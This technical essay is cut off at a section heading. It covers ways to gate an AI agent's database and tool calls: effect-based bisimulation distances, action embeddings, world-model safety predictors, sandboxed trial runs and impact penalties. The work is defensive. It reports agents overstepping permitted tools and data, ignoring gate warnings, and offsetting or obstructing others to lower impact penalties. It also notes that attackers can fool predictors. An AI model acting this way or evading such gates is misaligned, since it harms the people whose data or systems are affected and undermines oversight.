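A distance computed from the effects of calls can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for A and C, which a distance between text embeddings cannot. Reinforcement learning researchers developed such a distance in the 2000s to shrink large decision problems by merging states and actions that behave alike.

### When two states count as the same

Their usual model is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a stochastic transition function and a numerical reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward n steps ahead has γⁿ times the weight of an immediate one.

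Bisimulation is a strict equivalence between states that comes from the theory of concurrent programs. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. For example, two databases that differ only in a comment attached to a table are bisimilar if the reward ignores comments.

As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out, a tiny change in an estimated probability can make two bisimilar states count as different. A shop whose nightly backup succeeds 99.0% of the time would not be equivalent to one whose backup succeeds 99.1% of the time. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between states s and u:

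d(s, u) = max over a of [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + c_T K(P(s, a), P(u, a)) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probability of each next state. The weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1. Ferns and colleagues call c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ a natural choice, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9.

K is the Kantorovich distance. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the states, K is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them.

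The definition is circular because d appears inside K. Ferns and colleagues start with every distance at 0 and apply the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the remaining error is at most c_T to the power n, so with a weight c_T of 0.9 it falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds.

### Matching different actions in different states

The formula compares the same action in both states, which is too rigid for the shop. `DROP TABLE orders_test` does harm in C's state but not in A's, so the formula puts the two states as far apart as possible, even though the shop has all its orders in both.

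In *SMDP Homomorphisms* (2003), Ravindran and Barto had already allowed actions with different names to match. Their example is a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. Going east from one cell is equivalent to going north from its mirror image, because both moves end one step closer to the goal, in cells that also mirror each other. They define a homomorphism as a mapping to a simpler model that preserves rewards and transitions and can translate actions differently in each state.

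Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, proved that this is the same relation as "lax" bisimulation, in which each action needs only some counterpart in the other state. They then defined a distance between state-action pairs:

δ((s, a), (u, b)) = c_R |R(s, a) − R(u, b)| + c_T K(P(s, a), P(u, b))

This measure does not depend on how a and b are worded. The method computes the distance between two states by pairing each action in one state with its closest counterpart in the other, doing the same in the opposite direction, and taking the largest distance within any pair.

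Taylor and colleagues tested the lax metric on a cross-shaped map with 25 cells and a reward at the centre. No two cells are bisimilar, but the metric let them reduce the map to six or seven groups, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) restates the formula and adds that ordinary bisimulation metrics cannot represent such symmetries.

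### The four calls by effect

Suppose all that matters to the shop is whether its live orders survive. A call that leaves them intact earns 0. A call that destroys them earns −1, and so does every later step, because the shop can never fill the lost orders. The metric then sorts all states into two groups, "intact" and "lost". Intact states belong together regardless of which table holds the live orders, because each offers some harmless calls and some destructive ones.

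Let x be the distance between the two groups. For a harmless call in an intact state, the closest match in a lost state is a call that earns −1 and leaves the orders lost. This gives x = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x, so x = 1.

A earns 0 and leaves the orders intact, while B, C and D each earn −1 and leave them lost. Therefore

δ(A, B) = 0.1 × |0 − (−1)| + 0.9 × 1 = 1

δ(B, D) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

| Pair | Cosine of the texts | Distance by effect |
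|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.00 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.96 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.96 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.80 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.60 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.60 | 0 |

A and C have identical texts, but the distance between their effects is the largest the metric allows. C and D have the same effects even though they share less wording than almost any other pair.

Values between 0 and 1 arise when the outcome is uncertain. If the shop had a backup that restored orders_prod nine times out of ten, B's average reward would be −0.1 and the orders would stay lost with probability 0.1. Its distance from A would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1, and its distance from the original B would be 0.9.

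Taylor and colleagues also prove that the best long-run rewards achievable from two states differ by at most the distance between them divided by c_R, as long as γ is no larger than c_T. The same argument covers state-action pairs. After A, the shop can go on earning 0 forever. After B, its total is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. The difference is 10, which equals the bound of 1 / 0.1. If harm means long-run loss, the Lipschitz condition therefore holds with L = 10 for every pair of calls, including A and C.

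Guarantees are much weaker for a simplified model that merges state-action pairs with slightly different effects. In *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004), Ravindran and Barto consider a grid in which going east succeeds 90% of the time and going north 80%. They bound the loss from treating the two as equivalent. If the simplified model uses 85% for both, rewards span a range of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, their bound is 9, while the largest possible loss is 10. The actual loss may well be zero, because the best route can stay the same.

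### Embeddings learned from neighbouring actions

A program can also learn vectors for actions from records of behaviour, without computing the metric. The part of the record it uses determines what the vectors capture.

*The Natural Language of Actions* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2019) adapts word embeddings, which give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Its method, Act2Vec, defines an action's context as the actions that people perform just before and after it. After training on 70,000 drawings of squares, the vectors for the 12 pen strokes were arranged by direction. An agent that used these vectors to represent its earlier strokes learned to draw squares better than agents that used random vectors or simple labels.

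In a second experiment, they trained vectors on 3,000 moves a person made in a two-dimensional maze, then used them in a three-dimensional game where the agent collects good apples and avoids bad ones. Treating pairs of moves as single actions raised the total reward by 20% compared with using individual moves. Triples helped only when the agent explored by sampling evenly from clusters of similar actions.

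The largest experiment used over a million replays of the strategy game StarCraft II. Commands to train Marines, Medivacs and Widow Mines ended up in one cluster. A Medivac carries and heals soldiers and a Widow Mine blows things up, but players often build them together. Database commands would cluster in a similar way, since a nightly script that drops orders_test and then recreates it always runs `DROP TABLE` and `CREATE TABLE` together, although one undoes the other. Tennenholtz and Mannor also ignored the arguments of the StarCraft commands. Doing so in the shop would give A and B the same vector.

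They prove that an agent can treat two actions as one with little loss if the actions' associations with each possible next state differ by at most ε. However, the bound on the loss is 6γε / (1 − γ)⁴, or 54,000ε for a discount factor of 0.9. The largest possible loss in their setting is then 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002. They chose contexts made only of actions because contexts made of states are usually difficult to train on.

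### Embeddings learned from state changes

In *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict which action was taken from the states before and after a step. The network encodes the two states as a short vector and predicts the action from that vector. Actions with similar effects are hard to tell apart from the state change alone, so they end up with similar vectors. The training needs no rewards.

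The first test used a maze where an agent has up to 12 evenly spaced thrusters and chooses which to switch on, giving up to 4,096 possible actions. Descriptions of these actions can be misleading in the same way as the text of B and D. Switching on all 12 thrusters has the same effect as switching on none, because the thrusts cancel out and the agent doesn't move. The learned vectors largely reproduced the direction and size of each movement. As the number of actions grew from 16 to 4,096, a standard learning method did steadily worse, but the same method with the learned vectors did about equally well throughout.

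Chandak and colleagues then used click records to build simulated users for two recommendation systems, one with 1,498 software tutorials and the other with 1,843 editing tools. The learned vectors raised total reward up to twofold for the tutorials and threefold for the tools.

*Dynamics-aware Embeddings* (2019) extends the idea to sequences of actions. Its training keeps information about the outcome of a sequence and discards as much as possible about the sequence itself. An agent that picks a random vector for a four-step sequence then reaches nearly every state it could reach in four steps equally often. This makes exploration more efficient than choosing individual moves at random, because those moves tend to cancel out.

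A simulator can also be used to measure directly how similar the effects of two actions are. *Physical Reasoning Using Dynamics-Aware Models* (2021) runs pairs of actions in physics puzzles and trains a model to predict how similar their results are. In one puzzle, a model without this training failed to distinguish two sets of positions, while the new model solved the puzzle. But the average score rose only from 83.0 to 84.7, with margins of error of about 1 point.

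These methods could bring B closer to D and move it away from A. But Chandak and colleagues give each action a single vector, whatever the state. That works in a maze, where a thruster pushes the same way everywhere. In the shop, A and C are the same command, so they would share one vector, which would reflect some average of the past effects of `DROP TABLE orders_test`. Telling them apart requires a vector that represents the state and the action together.

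### Comparing described effects

*Beyond Syntax* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate phone apps and defines the meaning of an action as the change it causes on the screen. Developers usually train such agents to reproduce recorded actions exactly. An agent trained this way to remove text by tapping "Delete" may fail on a screen that offers only "Cut", even though "Cut" also removes the text.

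Their method, Action Semantics Learning, rewards an agent for choosing an action with the same effect as the recorded one. Since they have no list of equivalent actions, they estimate the similarity in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a description of the screen and the agent's action, and writes what it expects to change. It does the same for the recorded action.
2. BERT, an older encoder, computes an embedding of each description.
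3. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings becomes the reward.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and it did slightly better on all three tests than the same model after ordinary training. On AndroidWorld, which uses an emulated phone, success rose from 42.5% to 46.3%. All of that gain came from harder tasks, with success staying at 72.2% on easy tasks and rising from 3.1% to 12.5% on the hardest. On AndroidLab, success rose from 33.3% to 35.5%, a difference of less than one task because the test had only 30. The share of correct single steps in unfamiliar apps rose from 59.7% to 61.8%.

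This method still compares text, but the text describes the actions' effects. A language model might describe the effect of A as "the table orders_test no longer exists" and the effect of B as "the table orders_prod no longer exists". An encoder would probably score these descriptions as very similar, for the same reasons it scores the commands as similar. The scores would be more useful if the model wrote "nothing of value is lost" and "the shop has lost two million orders", but the method would then depend mostly on how well the model predicts consequences.

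Tang and colleagues always compare two actions on the same screen, so their training never includes a pair like A and C. A gate that compared new calls with examples approved last month would constantly have to compare such pairs. Training can also tolerate a noisy reward because the errors partly average out over some 72,000 examples, but averaging can't undo a deletion that a gate approves by mistake.

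### Embeddings adjusted by records of success

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers*, work on software that chooses which tools to offer a language model for each request. Their method starts from the embedding of each tool's description and shifts it towards requests for which the tool was right and away from those for which it was wrongly suggested:

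new vector = 0.7 × description + 0.3 × average success − 0.1 × average failure

The method then scales the vector back to length 1. In one example, a user wants the transcript of a strategy call with executives. The right tool, buildbetter, has an advertising slogan as its description and scores 0.276, while a tool for data on politicians' share trading scores 0.337. After the method has used four successes and seven failures, buildbetter scores 0.440 and the other tool scores 0.343.

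On MetaTool, a collection of 199 tools, the ranking score nDCG@5 rose from 0.869 to 0.940. On ToolBench it rose only from 0.834 to 0.848, still below the 0.853 scored by BM25, a plain word-matching method. ToolBench has 2,413 tools but only 357 training requests, so for most tools there were no successes to learn from.

No tool ran in these tests, and an "outcome" here is a human label marking a tool as suitable for a request. Chen and colleagues suggest using signals such as task completion in real systems, but many such measures would count B as a success because the command runs without an error. Each vector also represents a tool rather than an individual call.

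### What a distance by effect requires

Computing the metric requires knowing the transition function, and Ferns and colleagues assume a fixed and fully known decision process. In the shop, we can calculate the distance between A and C only if we already know that C destroys live orders, and anyone who knows that can block C without calculating a distance. A developer could use a learned predictor of the next state instead, but its errors would carry over into the distances.

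The metric is more useful for judging or training other measures. A developer could run pairs of commands on disposable copies of a database, calculate the distance between their effects, and train an encoder to match those distances. The encoder would still need both the command and a description of the database's state.

Computing the metric exactly is also impractical for anything as large as a database. The work grows with at least the fourth power of the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and the fourth power of a million is 10^24. The lax version also compares every action with every other, and Taylor and colleagues suggest sampling pairs to reduce this work. A simpler metric that Ferns and colleagues tested was 100 to 10,000 times faster. But with a discount factor of 0.9, it went from merging almost no states to merging all of them when the distance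 threshold for merging was raised slightly.

The worked example is easy to calculate because its states fall into only two groups. That grouping depends on the reward, which determines which differences count. If only lost orders count, emailing the customer list to a stranger is at distance 0 from A. If B scores −1 and D scores −0.9, because a dropped table takes longer to repair than an empty one, the distance between B and D becomes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

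The metric also accounts for delayed effects. Suppose the shop can always restore orders_prod from a backup at no cost, and the agent deletes the backup. No orders disappear, so the immediate reward is 0, the same as for A. But a single call can now destroy the orders, which was impossible before, so the states with and without the backup are at distance 1. Deleting the backup is therefore at distance 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from A.

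This is arguably too high, because the metric takes the worst mismatch over every available action, including actions a careful agent would never choose. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) reviews alternatives that preserve only what matters for a particular objective, some of which depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A measure that depends on the agent's choices would put the two states close together for an agent that never deletes live tables, but it would underestimate the danger if that agent made a mistake.

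The distance also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A command that recovered lost orders would be far from one that left them lost, just as B is far from A. To identify harm, a check has to use the rewards themselves or compare each call with a reference point, such as doing nothing.

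## Predicting a call's consequences before it runs

A check on a single call needs only an estimate of what that call will do in the current state, which it can compare with the outcomes the shop wants to avoid. Unlike a distance based on effects, it doesn't need the full transition function.

### From a proposed call to a decision

A predictive check works in three steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the check collects whatever it can observe of the state.
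2. A predictor estimates the next state, or estimates the risk of harm directly.
3. A gate compares the risk with a threshold. It then allows the call, blocks it, or returns it to the agent for revision.

In symbols, the gate allows the call a if

r(W(v, a)) ≤ τ

where v is the visible part of the state, W is the predictor, r scores the risk in the predicted outcome and τ is the threshold. Researchers call W a world model. It approximates the transition function T, but T takes the whole state as its input and W has only v.

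Many world models predict the agent's next observation, the text a call returns, rather than the state itself. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the state without producing informative output. In PostgreSQL, a successful `DROP TABLE` returns only "DROP TABLE", so a perfect forecast of the reply would be identical for A, B and C. A safety check therefore needs to forecast what happens to the data.

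A forecast of a call's consequences can come from a language model, a smaller network trained on records of agents' behaviour, or a trial run on a copy of the system.

| Source of the prediction | What it works from | Result for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The command and a description of the database | Same forecast, unless the description covers what orders_test holds |
| Small trained predictor | Embeddings of the command and of earlier results | Same score, unless the agent has already looked inside the table |
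| Run on a copy | The copied tables | Different rows disappear, if the copy is complete and recent |

If the description lists only the tables' names and columns, a language model will probably predict that a test table will disappear and rate the risk as low. It has no basis for a different answer in C, so Xiao's proof applies here too. Adding "last write: two minutes ago, by the web application" to the description of C can change the prediction, but a simple rule that checks live data could also use that information.

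### Language models as world models

ToolEmu (2024), an early use of the idea, had a language model generate the replies of an agent's tools so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without building the tools or endangering a real system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to predict such replies in terminals, phone apps, websites and other environments. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the sizes of the arrays that the program will run out of memory. The script contains most of the information needed for that prediction, whereas `DROP TABLE orders_test` contains almost none of the information needed for a prediction about C.

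*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check the actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety policies. It predicts what will change on the screen in the short term and how the action will affect the task in the long term, for instance by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors would accumulate. The model then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

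The motivating example is an agent that gets a project running by changing the computer's main Python version, which breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

The main experiments used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm has desktop tasks, and WASP has web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method on WASP, checks each action against the policies without forecasting its consequences.

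| Guard | OS-Harm: complied with policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied with policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large, but the argument for forecasting concerns delayed harm, where the evidence is thin. The published percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried a long-term risk, and that the unguarded agent broke a policy in only three of them. SafePred and the general safety prompt both reduced this to zero, so SafePred's advantage on delayed risks was mostly that the agent completed more tasks, about 11 of the 44 compared with one under the prompt. The 11 is an estimate from the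 overall and short-term totals, as the paper's own figure for these tasks, 35%, repeats the overall rate.

Chen and colleagues also had several guards label the individual steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so forecasting added about one percentage point at most. An 8-billion-parameter version of SafePred, trained on forecasts by larger models, did about as well on OS-Harm as one of those models. But its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle new tasks.

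A predictor can also look up missing information about the system's state. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, let a language model make up to six read-only queries to the live system before forecasting the result of a call. Agents used the forecasts to choose among several plans without running them. Across tests in customer service, everyday apps and office work, these agents completed an average of 40.07 percentage points more tasks than agents whose forecasts came from a single prompt. The gain over a specially trained world model was 12.36 points, in a comparison that used only one of the three language models. Li and colleagues measured task success, not safety, but the results suggest how much worse forecasts are when the predictor lacks the system's state.

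Choosing each query in the light of the last answer makes the search far shorter. Suppose the relevant fact lies at the end of D look-ups, each of which points to one of K possible places. Following the chain takes at most D + 1 reads. A method that has to choose all its reads in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D

where δ is the acceptable error rate and β is the number of bits in the fact. With three look-ups, ten possible places at each, an error rate of 0.1 and a ten-bit fact, that is 4 reads against 800. In the shop, a predictor might first read the application's settings, which name the table that receives new orders, and then look up the backup log for that table.

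*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also mislead a world model into predicting that a harmful action is harmless.

### A smaller trained predictor

Writing out a forecast takes time. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that SafePred, which forecasts in text, took 7 to 20 seconds per check. Their own guard, also called DreamGuard, takes 25 milliseconds on average because it predicts numbers instead of text.

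An encoder turns the task, each observation and each action into embeddings. A small network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts what the summary will be after the proposed action. It then uses the predicted summary to calculate two scores, one for whether the action is itself hazardous and one for whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

For the second score, training gives a step that comes k steps before the first hazardous action the target value

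e^(−(k − 1)/ρ)

up to a maximum distance, where ρ controls how quickly the value falls. If ρ is 2, the targets for the three steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting backwards. The network thus learns to react to early signs, but less strongly the further away the hazard is. DreamGuard blocks an action if the first score is high and holds it if a combination of the two is high.

Before any training on hazards, the network learns to predict the embedding of the next observation, with a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and real embeddings. It therefore inherits some weaknesses of embeddings. Suppose the agent counts the rows in orders_test and gets 200 in A and 4,000 in C. The network receives these counts only as embeddings, and Deng and colleagues found that embeddings capture numbers poorly. Later training on labelled hazards may compensate for this,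 but nobody has tested it on cases like A and C.

To set the threshold for holding an action, Lin and colleagues took the highest score in each of n safe runs and sorted them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of safe runs that may raise a false alarm. With 99 safe runs and α at 5%, it is the 95th score. The method controls false alarms only on runs like those in the calibration set, which came from SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. Lin and colleagues then used the same thresholds on three other collections.

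| Test | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

False alarms rose to 29.4% on AgentDojo. AgentDoG-1.5, a guard that makes no forecasts, caught almost as many unsafe runs there (76.6%) with fewer false alarms (19.6%). The excellent result on SafetyDrift probably comes from a small number of cases, since every detection and false-alarm rate published for it is a multiple of 1/27.

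SafePred's scores here are far worse than in its own paper, but the two tests measure different things. The original test let an agent revise its actions after a warning and measured the share of runs that complied with policy. Lin and colleagues counted how often each guard raised an alarm on recorded runs, mostly of agents calling tools. The gap still suggests that SafePred's performance depends heavily on the setting.

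Predicting the next summary mainly helped the network avoid flagging harmless runs. In one experiment, that step was removed, so the network scored the current summary instead. On ASSE-Security, the share of unsafe runs it caught barely changed, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

### Running the call on a copy

The third method applies the real transition function to a copy of the state. In PostgreSQL, the shop's check could open a transaction, run `DROP TABLE orders_test`, see which live orders are missing, and roll the transaction back. Some live orders would be missing in C, but none in A. The check would still need a way to recognize live orders, such as matching payment records. Scoring the change by the number of lost rows could be misleading, because a scratch table may hold more rows than a morning's sales. `DROP TABLE` also locks the table until the transaction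 ends, so in C the application could not save orders during the test.

A dry run lists a program's intended changes without making them. Terraform, for example, can show what a destroy command would remove. In the DataTalks.Club incident, that list would have included the production database, but someone would have had to read the list to notice.

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a whole system, and it must include the parts that affect the outcome. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a coding task that depended on a database. The researchers froze a machine partway through the task and had new agents continue from there. The agents succeeded in four of five runs when they received the full machine, including the database, and in none when they received only the code changes. A safety check could fail in the same way if its sandbox had the right tables but no rows, because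 A and C would then both delete an empty table.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy, queues its outgoing messages, and releases everything only after examining the task as a whole. In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work but would have deleted a very large number of files. The shadow copy revealed the full list, and Cordon discarded the deletions. The system stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. But the same researchers built the workflows, the imitation defences and Cordon's rules, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would catch harm in ordinary use.

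Li and colleagues note that making a faithful copy of a company's systems can be impractical or forbidden, because those systems can contain millions of records under different privacy restrictions.

### What a copy cannot reproduce

Many of an agent's actions have effects outside the sandbox. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking in which the airline will refund a reserved seat, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats an action as reversible only if the agent's own software can restore the earlier state without outside help. By that test, database changes inside a transaction are reversible, but emails, public posts and blockchain payments are not.

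Testing an email in a sandbox connected to the real mail server sends it, while testing with a fake server shows only that a message would go out. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast system for saving and restoring sandboxes, notes that undoing a write to a remote database needs cooperation from the service that runs it. *Planarian* (2026) partly addresses this by capturing local and remote state together as one restorable version. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) recommends holding back network traffic and other outside effects until the system accepts the agent's work. This prevents the test from accidentally sending an email, but it doesn't show what would happen after the email was sent.

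Other people's reactions are the hardest part of a call's consequences to simulate. A supplier who receives a payment may ship the goods within the hour, and a customer who receives a wrong invoice may pay it, complain or leave. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model to consider several plausible replies from a user before predicting one. The prediction is a reasonable guess, but the real reply may be one that the model considered unlikely or didn't consider.

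Research systems also rarely include a way to undo changes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

Copies also go out of date. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that the data may change between an agent planning a call and running it, because other programs and people use the same data. Suppose the check tests `DROP TABLE orders_test` on a copy at 12:00 and finds it harmless. If a developer points the application at `orders_test` at 12:05 and the agent runs the command at 12:10, the command deletes a table the application is now using.

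### Whether predictions make agents safer

A good prediction prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing agents with no predictor, agents that could choose to consult one, and agents with a gate that checked eligible actions and returned risky ones for revision. The predictions followed SafePred's design, and by default the same model acted and predicted.

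Four models acted as agents in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows, with a safety score from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent goes beyond the tools, data or information flows it is permitted to use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, and the table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent demonstrably completed the task safely. Each cell lists the results with no predictor, an optional predictor and a mandatory check, in that order.

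| Acting model | Workflows: safety | Workflows: completion | Household: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

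Safety did not rise steadily as the predictor became more involved. An optional predictor lowered the workflow score for two models, while the mandatory check raised it for all four by 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. In the household tasks, however, the mandatory check helped only Gemini and made the other three models slightly or clearly worse.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower than when no predictor was available. Qwen's workflow safety score without a predictor ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs, so Gemini's 2.7-point gain in that score may also be noise.

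With the mandatory check, the models used an average of about 850,000 tokens per workflow, 6.31 times as many as without a predictor. In the household tasks, they used 3.15 times as many as without one. Much of the increase came from resending the history and policies to the predictor for every proposal and revision.

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven predictors on recorded runs, asking whether the current action or a specific later one would be risky. They looked up to five actions ahead in the workflows and two in the household tasks. For several models, recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags, fell clearly beyond the first action, though overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions were harmless. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well when it judged a later action directly. Delayed harm is the main reason to use a predictor instead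 of a simple check on the current action, but most of these models were worse at detecting it than at detecting immediate harm.

Another experiment altered the predictions before they reached the agent or the gate. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety gains need not come from using a prediction's content. But the gate still received the original verdict on each action, so it could keep blocking risky ones, and the agent lost only the advice on what to do instead.

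Reversing the verdicts as well made the gate block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky, yet Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1. Its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Safety scores were probably high because most actions are safe, so the reversed gate blocked most of the work and left the agents few chances to break rules. A gate's safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

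Accurate predictions did not eliminate violations. When a sandbox run replaced the forecast, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's (84.7) and GLM's (73.8) were slightly lower than with ordinary forecasts. The sandbox tested one action at a time and reported only what the available safety checks could detect, so an action could pass and a later one could still break a rule.

A warning can get lost during a run. In one household task, an agent was to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not support this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still live, but the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. In several workflows, agents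 treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of decisions they had already made. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast and broke an access rule.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) reported similar problems in nine models that were offered a simulator as an optional tool. In the games, navigation and robot-arm tasks, the simulator was a clone of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Even so, average success fell for six models, rose by 1 or 2 points for two and stayed the same for one. Some models rarely used the tool, and GPT-5 never used it on the separate image questions, where a video model supplied the simulations. Others simulated the same situation repeatedly without making progress, or misread the result. Requiring a simulation before every action lowered average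 success further.

These were not safety tests, and most of the models are now old. But the results suggest that a shop shouldn't rely on its agent to look up the consequences of `DROP TABLE orders_test` and draw the right conclusion. A gate outside the agent can at least make sure the check happens.

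## Measuring how much an action changes

A gate that predicts the outcome of a call still has to decide whether that outcome is acceptable. Any list the shop made of outcomes to avoid would have gaps. An impact measure instead assigns a number to how much an action changes the world. The aim is for an agent to do its task and leave everything else roughly as it was. Naiff and Goel (2023) call the second part of this aim "do nothing else" in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals.

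### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with very powerful AI systems, for which even filtering spam could be a dangerous goal, because shutting down the internet would achieve it. They proposed that such a system should maximize

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the system's impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so no success at the task can make up for an unlimited impact.

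To measure R, they compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. Physically, almost any action eventually changes everything a little, so they describe the world by a long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for the values of all these quantities, then

R = max over v of |P(V = v | on) − P(V = v | off)|

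Because the measure uses probabilities, it does not count effects that nobody could predict. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote then decides a very close election. The breakfast changed the result, but many other small things could have done so too, and knowing that the AI was on would not have helped anyone predict the winner. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that if the list included millions or billions of quantities, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

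Their proposal was theoretical. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into something an agent could learn from, by giving it at each step

r(s, a) − β × d(s', b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s' is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s' deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. The baseline and the deviation measure are separate choices, and each can cause different problems.

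### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With most deviation measures, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it. In the shop, new orders move things away from the starting state all day, so an agent with this baseline could reduce its penalty by blocking them.

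Another baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to interfere with the customer's meal, but it can lead to "offsetting". In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because it would have broken if they had never acted. By the same logic, an agent that earned a reward for rescuing orders from a failing disk might then delete them.

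*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back. A gate using this baseline would compare the result of running a call with the result of not running it.

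### Relative reachability

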